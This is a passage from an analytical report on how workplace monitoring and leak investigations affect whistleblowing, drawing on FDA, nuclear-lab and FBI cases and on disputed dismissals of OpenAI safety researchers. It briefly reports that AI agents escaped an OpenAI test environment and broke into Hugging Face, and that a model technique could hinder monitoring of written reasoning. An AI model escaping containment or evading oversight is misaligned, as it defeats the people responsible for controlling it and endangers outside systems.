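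It is unclear whether an employer's surveillance would have a larger or smaller effect than a government's. An employer is much more likely to act on what it sees, but someone who thinks a model could kill people has a strong reason to speak, while Wikipedia readers lose little by skipping an article.

### The missing test

Very little research has directly tested whether an employer's monitoring reduces whistleblowing, and none of the studies above compares reports from monitored and unmonitored employees. The argument for a chilling effect at labs combines separate findings: monitored staff feel they have less privacy, auditors say they would report less if the firm disclosed their names, and government surveillance seems to discourage some lawful reading and speech. These findings make a chilling effect at labs more plausible but don't establish it.

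Monitoring could encourage some reports. An engineer who says that a director deleted a test result has a much stronger case if a log that nobody can edit records the deletion. That helps only if someone independent of the director can read the log.

A better test seems feasible, since hotline providers already count reports each month. If enough companies disclosed when they introduced monitoring, researchers could compare their report counts with those of companies that introduced it later, as Pierce and colleagues did with theft-monitoring software in restaurants.

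Researchers would have to interpret a fall in reports carefully, because monitoring might deter theft and leave employees with less to report, or it might make them afraid to report. Complaints about conduct that the software wouldn't deter would help separate the two explanations. Software that watches file transfers, for example, shouldn't make managers any less likely to harass people, so if harassment complaints also fell after a company installed it, fear would be the more likely reason. Researchers would also need to count reports about colleagues separately from reports about management, because the first could rise and the second fall while the total stayed the same.

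### What staff at AI labs know and expect

AIWI has surveyed employees of frontier AI companies about reporting. *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, describes the main results. Most respondents didn't know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. About half weren't confident they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious concern, and more than 90 per cent couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, add that every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

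How much this unanimous result shows depends on the sample size, which neither the podcast's summary nor the article gives. Suppose that a quarter of all lab staff did trust the government to act. If AIWI had asked ten people at random, there would be about a 6 per cent chance (0.75 to the tenth power) that all ten lacked confidence, so a unanimous result wouldn't be very surprising. With 100 people it would be practically impossible. Neither source explains how AIWI recruited people, and they may not resemble a random sample, since staff who already distrust their employer have more reason to talk to a whistleblowing charity.

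AIWI also campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, so it has an interest in finding that staff don't understand them. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, donates to AIWI. Even so, if a company's staff do understand its policy, the company could easily show this by publishing its own survey.

Insiders' comments to AIWI suggest what keeps them quiet. One called it "uncomfortable" to ask about the whistleblowing procedures directly. Another expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Companies would find it hard to address this second fear, because a ban on retaliation is much easier to enforce against a dismissal than against a dull assignment. At least one former insider told AIWI that managers were automatically notified when their staff took training on internal whistleblowing. If so, routine record-keeping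 exposed people who were only learning how to report. This is one person's account, but a lab could check its own training system in an afternoon.

All six companies that AIWI assessed when it launched the campaign in 2025 said they had a whistleblowing policy, but only OpenAI had published its policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. The Information reports that an unnamed company answered AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's forum post *Call on AI Companies* is more positive about at least one of the companies, saying that conversations with individuals there had left an "okay" impression of its system.

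The answers concern how people expect their company or the government to treat a complaint. They don't show whether lab staff would report a colleague they suspected of theft, since someone who distrusts both the company and the government might still readily turn in a spy.

AIWI has since designed a second survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part, and the questions cover knowledge of reporting channels and barriers to speaking up. AIWI doesn't record who the respondents are, so it checks that they work at a lab by controlling where it recruits them and asking trivial questions that only an insider could answer. It still can't draw a random sample, because the labs hold the staff lists. The survey page asks people on a work device or an insecure network to switch before they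 begin. This advice is sensible, but it may put off the employees who worry most about monitoring, whose answers would be the most useful.

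## Government records: surveillance of scientists and secret-keepers

Government agencies have faced the same problem as AI labs for decades, and inspectors and congressional committees have published a good deal about what went wrong. From April 2010, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, recorded the office computer screens of five of its scientists. The recordings captured the scientists' messages to Congress and to their lawyers. AIWI's advice to avoid work devices would have helped them.

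### The FDA's recordings

The five worked at the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health. From 2007, scientists there complained that managers were letting unsafe cancer-detection devices onto the market. They took the complaint to Congress, to the Office of Special Counsel (the federal agency that protects whistleblowers) and, in January 2009, to Barack Obama's transition team. Newspapers then began quoting internal documents about devices still under review. These contained manufacturers' confidential information, which FDA staff generally may not give out.

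The most detailed account of the FDA's response is *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014), by the inspector general of HHS, the FDA's parent department. In October 2009, after a reporter quoted an internal memo in a phone interview, the FDA's device centre checked who had opened the relevant files. Only one scientist had done so without a valid reason. In March 2010 the New York Times quoted that scientist in an article about the FDA's review of a General Electric device, and on 16 April the company's lawyers asked for an investigation. Six days later, a contractor remotely installed surveillance software on the scientist's laptop.

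The narrow check of the file log gave the centre reasonable grounds for suspicion, but the monitoring software collected much more. One program captured the screen every few seconds and recorded every keystroke, including passwords, although the inspector found no evidence that anyone looked at the keystrokes. Another copied the hard drive and any personal memory stick plugged into the computer. Contractors searched tens of thousands of screenshots by hand for terms such as "colonography". By the end of June 2010, the FDA was monitoring four more scientists.

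*Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014), a House Oversight Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee staff report for two senior Republicans, lists other material the FDA collected, including emails to congressional staff, messages to lawyers, and draft whistleblower complaints with editing notes in the margins. The inspector found no evidence that the FDA had set out to read any of this. The software recorded whatever was on the screen, so a lab using it would collect the same kinds of material even with the best intentions.

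The inspector called the FDA's concern about leaks reasonable but criticised its response. The FDA had no policy on monitoring employees, didn't consult lawyers before it started, and apparently never considered another method. House Democrats defended the surveillance by citing the inspector's conclusion that it was "reasonable", according to Associated Press' *Republicans blast FDA monitoring of whistleblowers* (2014), though the inspector had applied that word only to the concern. The Republican staff report went further than the inspector and called the surveillance unlawful to the extent that it covered messages to Congress and the Office of Special Counsel. The scientists had already sued, and the inspector declined to prejudge the case.

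Every time FDA staff logged on, they clicked "OK" on a notice saying they had no right to privacy on the system. But the FDA also let them check personal email at work, and few people would guess from a standard notice that someone might recover deleted files from their personal memory sticks.

The monitoring most clearly failed Leventhal's rule of bias suppression, which says that decision-makers should set aside self-interest. The scientists had accused the centre's managers of misconduct, and the managers then approved the monitoring, wrote the search terms and reviewed the screenshots. An earlier attempt to protect whistleblowers may have contributed to this. Jeffrey Shuren, the centre's director, told congressional investigators that the FDA's internal affairs office would normally have handled such a leak. But after Senator Charles Grassley objected to that office investigating whistleblowers,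 the FDA's commissioner had told it to stay out of such cases, and nobody independent took its place. The department's inspector turned the case down in May 2010 for lack of evidence of a crime, and by then the managers were already monitoring their critic.

Shuren also described a "toxic" workplace in which the first scientist's opponents were afraid to speak up. That may be true, and whistleblowers can be difficult colleagues. The staff report said managers should have dealt with bad conduct directly, through ordinary personnel procedures.

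The FDA gained very little security. It never proved who had leaked to the newspapers, partly because the software recorded only what the scientists did after it was installed. The contractor told the inspector that past leaks are generally impossible to reconstruct because private email leaves few traces. The centre did conclude that one employee had emailed confidential information to outsiders in the summer of 2010, and it apologised to several companies. The Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone. Four of the five scientists lost their positions, though one later got a temporary reappointment.

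In May 2012, a contractor hired to print the surveillance records put about 80,000 pages of them on a public website for six days. They included confidential FDA documents and the scientists' messages to their lawyers. The surveillance programme was meant to stop leaks, but it led to a bigger one. A lab that records its researchers' screens also creates a new store of secrets that it has to protect.

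In 2013, the FDA began requiring written authorisation from a senior official, legal advice, and limits on the length and scope of any monitoring. The congressional staff thought these rules were too weak because officials could still read protected messages, and they wanted the FDA to filter those messages out. Their criticism seems right, since approving the monitoring in advance doesn't stop the software from collecting protected messages later.

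The FDA's scientists had more protection than most AI lab employees have. The US Constitution restricts government searches, and federal law bars agencies from retaliating against whistleblowers. The health secretary asked an independent inspector to investigate, and the inspector published the findings. An AI company's board could commission a similar review, but employees might never see the findings.

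### Polygraphs at the nuclear laboratories

The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, decided to test employees who had done nothing to attract suspicion, whereas the FDA had begun with a suspect.

The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* traces the department's polygraph programme to 1998, when intelligence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, but they brought 59 charges over the handling of classified information, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one. By then the department had started its first polygraph screening, which covered about 800 people in March 1999. Congress twice ordered the department to expand the screening, which could eventually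 cover more than 20,000 staff.

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while someone answers questions. The examiner looks for stronger reactions to the important questions than to comparison questions. Fear of being thought a liar can cause the same reactions as lying. This problem is worse in screening, where the questions are vague. An engineer asked "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may remember a careless remark at a conference and react strongly, though the true answer is no.

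The department asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) drew on 57 studies, nearly all of them weak. Polygraphs did much better than chance when examiners asked about a specific event, such as a mock theft, but were almost certainly less accurate for general screening. The council imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and generously assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

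| How the examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Spies as a share of those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| To avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

The second setting classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would be correct for 99.9 per cent, since only ten are spies. The council called the choice between the two settings "unacceptable" and concluded that agencies shouldn't rely on polygraphs to screen employees.

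Polygraph screening failed mainly because it was inaccurate, and the lack of a good way to correct mistakes made this worse. In medicine, a doctor can usually follow a doubtful screening result with a better test. The council found no such follow-up for the polygraph, so a loyal physicist who failed had to wait for an investigation that might find nothing and still not remove the doubt. The errors may also affect some groups more than others. The council cited evidence that truthful people can react as liars are expected to if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty. After the Lee case, Chinese-American scientists had reason to worry about both stigma and presumed guilt.

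Many of the scientists objected to polygraphs from the start. An expert panel reported to Congress in 2000 that laboratory staff had a "very negative" attitude to the tests, an attitude the panel considered irrational in some cases. The panel called the polygraph an essential part of counterintelligence, but the scientists turned out to be right about its accuracy. AI researchers build and test classifiers, so a lab should expect them to ask for the error rate of any system that scores them.

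Based on field reports and indirect evidence, the council thought it likely that the polygraph had deterred some spies and encouraged some people to admit to violations. Both effects depend on people's belief in the test rather than its accuracy. An employer that publishes the error rate honestly therefore weakens the deterrent, while exaggerating the accuracy means deceiving loyal staff. Managers who trust the test too much could also neglect other precautions.

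In April 2003 the department's secretary, Spencer Abraham, proposed to keep the screening, arguing that the department used results only to trigger further investigation. Senators from both parties objected. In September his deputy recommended cutting the number of people affected to about 4,500, and in October 2006 the department stopped routinely screening people without a specific cause. It kept some random tests and tests prompted by specific triggers, such as unreported foreign contacts, and expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people the following year. Examiners had to record every test on video, which gives people who dispute a result some evidence to use.

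US labs couldn't easily copy the original programme, because a 1988 law generally restricts private employers' use of polygraphs for screening, with exceptions for some government contractors. But they could repeat the programme's mistake with other tools, including the integrity tests that RAND suggests for its fourth security level.

The council warned that suspicion, or fear of it, could drive skilled staff away from agencies. Losing staff this way would probably also harm an AI lab more than an agency. A nuclear weapons designer who quits has few other places to do the same work, but an AI researcher may be able to join a rival within weeks. The researcher would still remember the lab's methods, so an intrusive test could cause the loss of secrets that it was meant to prevent.

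### Insider threat programmes after 2011

Obama extended insider threat monitoring across the government through Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, the year after WikiLeaks began publishing a collection of US diplomatic cables. The order set up a task force on insider threats, staffed by the FBI and the national counterintelligence office, and required agencies to create their own programmes. Minimum standards for those programmes followed in November 2012.

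Training slides released by the FBI (2014) show how leakers and whistleblowers could be confused. The slides describe an insider threat as someone who gives "sensitive/classified information to an unauthorized person", and list leaks to the media and bloggers as a type of threat. This description is fair for classified information, but "sensitive" covers much more. The HHS Office of Inspector General explains that whistleblower law can protect disclosures to the press unless another law specifically prohibits them. An employee who tells a reporter about an unclassified safety failure could therefore be acting legally and still match the slides' description.

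Grassley, who had helped write the 1989 Whistleblower Protection Act, asked the FBI for its training materials in December 2013. The FBI's records show that it sent two training films two weeks later, though he had requested other materials too. In April 2014, FBI officials had a meeting with Senate staff about the programme that went badly.

In *Whistleblower Protections*, a speech to the Senate, Grassley (2014) said the head of the FBI's insider threat programme had told Senate staff that whistleblowers would have to "register" to be protected, and that the officials then walked out after ten minutes. In its note of the meeting, the FBI accused the Senate staff of "badgering" and wrote instead that, as far as the official knew, the bureau suspended an insider threat investigation if its subject was a whistleblower. An FBI spokesman later denied any plan to register whistleblowers and blamed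 a misunderstanding, according to *Intelligence security initiatives have chilling effect on federal whistleblowers, critics say*.

Whichever account is right, the policy in the FBI's note has two problems. Investigators can suspend a case for a whistleblower only if they know who the whistleblower is, and many depend on staying anonymous. An automatic suspension would also give a thief a reason to file a complaint. A lab would do better to let the investigation of the suspected theft continue under someone with no stake in the complaint.

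Grassley accepted that agencies could monitor work computers. He objected to monitoring that exposed whistleblowers to the people they had accused, and this objection grew more urgent when James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, proposed monitoring the electronic behaviour of people with security clearances both at work and off the job. Grassley suggested separating whistleblowers' messages from the rest and letting only a few people read them. A lab could adopt both measures without monitoring anyone less.

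Stronger legal protection came in stages. In October 2012, Obama issued a directive with limited protection for whistleblowers who handle classified information, and in 2014 Congress passed stronger protection for intelligence staff. FBI employees waited longer, until a law signed in December 2016 extended their protection to disclosures to their supervisors, the Office of Special Counsel and Congress. Four months later, the FBI's official policy still contained incorrect guidance for employees, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on FBI to Comply with Whistleblower Protection Law* (2017). The bureau didn't update its training until that August, as POGO's *Senators Press FBI for Updates on Whistleblower Reforms* reports.

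That was a failure of informational justice, since the FBI was telling staff the wrong rules after Congress had changed them. Secrecy agreements have had the same problem. A 2012 law requires federal agencies to state in these agreements that employees keep their right to report wrongdoing. In a letter to the government's personnel office, Grassley (2026) described a 2014 survey of 15 departments. Only the Treasury could document full compliance, and four didn't reply.

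The same dispute returned in May 2026, when the personnel office proposed a standard secrecy agreement for federal workers. The office cited recent leaks about immigration enforcement and a raid on Venezuela, according to NHPR's *Tired of leaks, the Trump administration wants federal workers to sign NDAs* (2026). Its director said whistleblower laws "remain fully intact", as quoted in FEDmanager's *OPM Proposes Governmentwide NDA as Part of Crackdown on Federal Leaks* (2026). Grassley agreed that leaks can endanger lives, but pointed out that the draft's list of permitted disclosures left out the Office of Special Counsel. An employee deciding whether to report would rely on that list, and a mistake could lead to penalties including dismissal and criminal charges.

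Outsiders can't tell how much security the insider threat programmes have added. When an FBI official briefed the House intelligence committee in 2014 on subjects including the programme, most of the discussion was too highly classified for the FBI to record in its own log of the meeting. The programmes may have stopped serious spies, but the public record isn't enough to show that the added security was worth the effect on reporting.

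Labs have no clearance system of their own, so their staff face different risks from federal employees. A federal employee who loses a clearance may be unable to do the job. The Washington Times (2024) quotes Grassley's warning that FBI employees feared indefinite unpaid leave "with little recourse to appeal" if they reported wrongdoing and the bureau suspended their clearances. A lab can also suspend someone's access, but it can't stop a rival from hiring them. However, federal law sets out how an employee can challenge a clearance suspension as retaliation, even if agencies don't always follow it. An engineer's options for appeal at a lab depend largely on what the company chooses to offer.

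## Disputes at AI labs: when leak investigations meet safety concerns

In 2024 and again in 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers for allegedly mishandling information, and some of them said the real reason was their concern for safety or security. Nobody has published a review of either dispute like the one of the FDA's surveillance, in which an inspector could read the agency's files and publish the findings. The public therefore has only the two sides' statements, and OpenAI's are much shorter.

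### Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to train AI systems whose work humans can't reliably check. In 2024 he described his dismissal on a podcast, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) summarised his account in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and methods from espionage, especially by China, and had shared it with the board after a major security incident. He said the human resources department gave him an official warning for sharing it and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

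OpenAI later went through his communications and fired him, mainly for leaking. Six months earlier he had shared a planning document with outside researchers. He said he had removed the confidential parts first, and that the company objected only to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans) in 2027–2028, a timescale his team had already made public. OpenAI also told him he hadn't been forthcoming about who received the document, and criticised him for discussing AI policy with a think tank and a friend. He said several dozen former colleagues confirmed that such conversations were normal.

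Aschenbrenner's most serious claim is that the company told him it would only have warned him if he hadn't written the memo. If that is true, the company fired him because of the memo, even if the leak was a real breach. An employer that warns most people who break a rule but fires the one who complained to the board is retaliating, even when the rule is legitimate.

This is only his account. OpenAI hadn't answered when thezvi wrote, more than a week after the podcast. OpenAI later told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

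Investigators who read everything a person has written will usually find some breach. Suppose a careful employee has a 5 per cent chance each month of breaking a vague rule about what staff may tell outsiders. Over two years, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 per cent. A minor breach in one person's messages therefore means little unless the company knows how many it would find in everyone else's.

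### The exit agreements and the "right to warn"

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner shortly before he would have received equity worth nearly a million dollars. He said the company offered him the equity if he signed its exit documents, and he refused.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to build advanced AI responsibly. The exit papers included a promise not to criticise OpenAI. Kokotajlo said the papers and his exchanges with the company made clear that he would lose equity he had already earned if he didn't sign within 60 days. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity.

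These agreements may have silenced more people than any monitoring programme. They applied to people whom nobody suspected of anything, and they meant that criticism could cost employees money just when they had stopped depending on the company for a salary. After the terms became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed away from the threat to take back equity, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. But thezvi pointed out that OpenAI had said only that it did not "intend to enforce" the ban on criticism, which is weaker than cancelling it.

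On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism about risks and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked for a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

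Their last and most controversial request was that companies not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, called this "obviously crazy" because it would let safety staff disclose secrets, some of them potentially dangerous, on their own judgement. He also thought it would damage an arrangement that had served everyone well, in which lab leaders let staff warn about AI in public as long as they kept confidential information private.

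Achiam's worry about secrets is reasonable, but the signatories had accepted part of it by agreeing that staff should first use a company's anonymous process once an adequate one existed. The remaining disagreement is over who decides that the process has failed. An employee may decide too early, and a company that has ignored a warning is unlikely to admit it.

The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name, and he said he had nothing in particular to warn about.

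OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and the company's safety leaders. By 2025 it had also published its whistleblowing policy. These are improvements on the exit agreements, but a company hotline does not meet the signatories' standard of "verifiably anonymous", which would require a way for staff to check that nobody at the company could trace a report.

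### Searching for a leaker with ChatGPT

In February 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff had a new way to investigate leaks to the press. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The software finds files and channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

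The only source for this account is one person familiar with the matter, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. OpenAI engineers have separately presented an internal AI agent that can search Slack messages and documents, so the company could plausibly build such a tool.

Suppose investigators use the tool to find out who had access to three secret facts in an article. The first is in a file that 400 employees can open, the second is in a channel with 60 members, and the third is in a document shared with 25 people. Only 12 people had access to all three. If one of them is the leaker, the other 11 are innocent. With nothing else to distinguish them, each has a one-in-twelve chance of being guilty, or about 8 per cent. That is higher than the 3.5 per cent for people flagged by the detector in the earlier example, mainly because investigators start from a leak they know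 happened.

The leaker may not be among the 12. Reporters often combine facts from several people, and two employees who each passed on part of the story might not appear on the combined list. The leaker could also have heard the third fact over lunch. Access records don't show what people said aloud or did on their own phones.

When a leak leads to an article about safety, the short list of suspects is also likely to include people who may look guilty simply because of their work. The people who can open a file about a model's dangerous behaviour are mostly those who study it, and they are the most likely to have complained about it internally. An investigator who treats access as opportunity and a past complaint as motive could build a convincing case against almost any safety researcher on the list.

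### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's main technical contact at the company, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation.

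Both also studied whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. On 1 September, The Information reported on a technique in OpenAI's new Astra model that could make this harder. Eight days later, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter asking how OpenAI had assessed the effect of such changes on oversight, and whether the company had refused any information to METR or to Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation involved in the investigation.

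On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI told the newspaper that the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). The company didn't say what the information was. Anonymous sources named the researchers to the Journal as Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

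Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded a week later with posts on social media and a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being the source for The Information's article, which they said had undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits for models that people can't monitor. They also denied telling the press about their dismissal.

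Each described a different reason for the firing. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The company said orally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Korbak wrote, "Talking to METR was my job" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The three added in the letter that OpenAI was still writing its investigation policies during the investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood.

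Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access so she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She said she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

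Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed all three researchers because they put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

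OpenAI replied the next morning that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company also said that it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It praised "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas". It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, whose future at the company had been one of the researchers' main worries. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with a number of violations.

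Reports about the evidence appeared later in October. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected them of passing on model designs. It also mentioned the arrest of Alfozan in the same weeks, though no public information connects the cases.

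Redwood had a part in the Hugging Face investigation, so contact with its staff can't have been forbidden in itself. The main question is what the researchers told Greenblatt, and the deleted messages can't answer it. Many people in security habitually use disappearing messages. But a company that lets staff talk to outside investigators has a legitimate interest in keeping a record, and if OpenAI had told staff to keep one, turning on deletion would be a breach whatever the messages contained. By deleting the messages, the researchers also lost evidence that might have cleared them.

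The record also omits how OpenAI came to check personal phones. The researchers may have handed them over willingly, or because they felt that refusing would make them look guilty. Either way, other staff now have reason to think that a leak investigation could extend to their personal phones.

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, sent Altman 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why sharing it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The deadline was 13 November, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI answered. No lawsuit by the three or independent review is publicly known to have tested either side's account.

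The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If so, staff were willing to report the problem internally, and the failure was in how the company handled their warning.

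### How fair were the procedures?

The table compares what is publicly known about the two disputes with six ordinary tests of a fair procedure. Everything in the middle column comes from Aschenbrenner.

| Test | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice: did staff know the rule beforehand? | He says he followed normal practice | Disputed: OpenAI calls its policies clear; the three say some were still being written |
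| Voice: could they answer before the decision? | OpenAI interviewed him, partly about his team's loyalty | Not on a rumoured allegation about a board memo, they say; otherwise not known |
| Consistency: did others get the same treatment? | He says colleagues did the same things; OpenAI's treatment of them is not known | Not known |
| Reasons: did the company explain itself? | Yes, though he thinks the main reason was a pretext | Korbak and Wang each report a brief reason; Balesni's is not known |
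| Neutrality: did someone without a stake decide? | Not known | Not known |
| Appeal: could anyone reverse the decision? | Not known | Not known; they wrote to oversight bodies afterwards |

The most important missing information is probably whether OpenAI treated similar cases the same way. Its account becomes much more believable if it has fired other people for similar handling of information, including some who never raised a safety concern. But if dozens of employees talked to outside researchers the same way and only these three lost their jobs, the researchers' account becomes much more believable. OpenAI has the records to check this, but they aren't public.

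OpenAI may have good reasons for saying so little. If an employee described an unreleased model's design to an outsider, the company can't prove it in public without describing the design again. Anything it says about a former employee could also end up in a lawsuit or harm that person's career. The researchers can choose which parts of the story to tell. So OpenAI's silence about the details is poor evidence that it has something to hide.

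Confidentiality doesn't explain all the gaps, though. OpenAI could say who investigated, whether the three had a chance to answer every allegation, and whether anyone reviewed the decision, without revealing model secrets. It could also have given Korbak its reasons in writing, since he already knew what he had told METR. The Safety and Security Committee could read the full file and publish only its conclusion. Its members aren't independent of OpenAI, but they would at least be separate from the managers who made the decision.

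Wang's account should worry a security team most, even though it has the least to do with AI safety. She says she noticed that she had access she shouldn't have, asked the company to remove it, and immediately reported her own mistake. Labs need employees to make such reports. OpenAI says there were several violations, and it may have evidence that would change how the case looks. But colleagues who have heard only her version might tell nobody if they open an email they shouldn't have.

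### Leaving in order to speak

Jacob Coxon quit his job as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). He then agreed to testify at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, where the head of the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities would represent the company.

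Coxon warned about the race between AI companies, which he could do without revealing a document or a test result. That may be why no public dispute over a leak followed. Someone worried about a particular failed test can't easily do the same, because the warning is hard to believe without the evidence, which is confidential.

Resigning also has drawbacks for the lab and the public. Coxon can no longer see what Anthropic does, and his information gets older every month. The same was true of the other two former lab researchers whom The Straits Times expected at the hearing, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. It is not publicly known whether Coxon first took his concerns to managers or how they responded, so his case can't show whether Anthropic handles internal criticism better or worse than OpenAI.

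### How many people stayed quiet?

Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissal had made their former coworkers afraid to speak. They may well be right, as they presumably still know people at OpenAI. But they have an interest in saying so, and neither they nor OpenAI has published any figures.

Counting public disputes wouldn't show whether employees had become more willing to raise safety concerns. Suppose that in an ordinary year 40 employees take a concern to a manager and two talk to a journalist. After a dismissal that frightens staff, 25 go to a manager and four to a journalist. The public would see twice as many disclosures and might conclude that staff had become bolder, although the total number of employees raising concerns had fallen from 42 to 29.

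There are also some signs of openness. The researchers mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, while no current OpenAI employee signed the 2024 "right to warn" letter by name. This may be partly because signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than accusing one's own manager. The petition also came before the dismissals, so it can't show how willing people are to speak now.

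OpenAI could compare the number of internal reports before and after 1 October, but the result would be hard to interpret. The Hugging Face break-in gave staff more to report, and publicity about the firings may have reminded some of them that a hotline existed. An answer to Casar's question about other dismissals would help establish whether OpenAI retaliates, but it wouldn't show how many employees decided not to report something after seeing what happened to Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

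## Law and programme design: monitoring that leaves reporting possible

An employee who loses their job in a dispute like the ones at OpenAI may have a legal claim, depending largely on their role, what they disclosed and whom they told.

### What the law protects

| Law | Who can rely on it | What they can disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of serious AI incidents | A danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |
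| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A suspected breach of any law | A public agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Employees, contractors and consultants | Trade secrets, in order to report a suspected breach of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | A possible breach of securities law | The SEC |
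| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | A breach of the EU's AI Act | The employer, a public authority or, in limited circumstances, the public |

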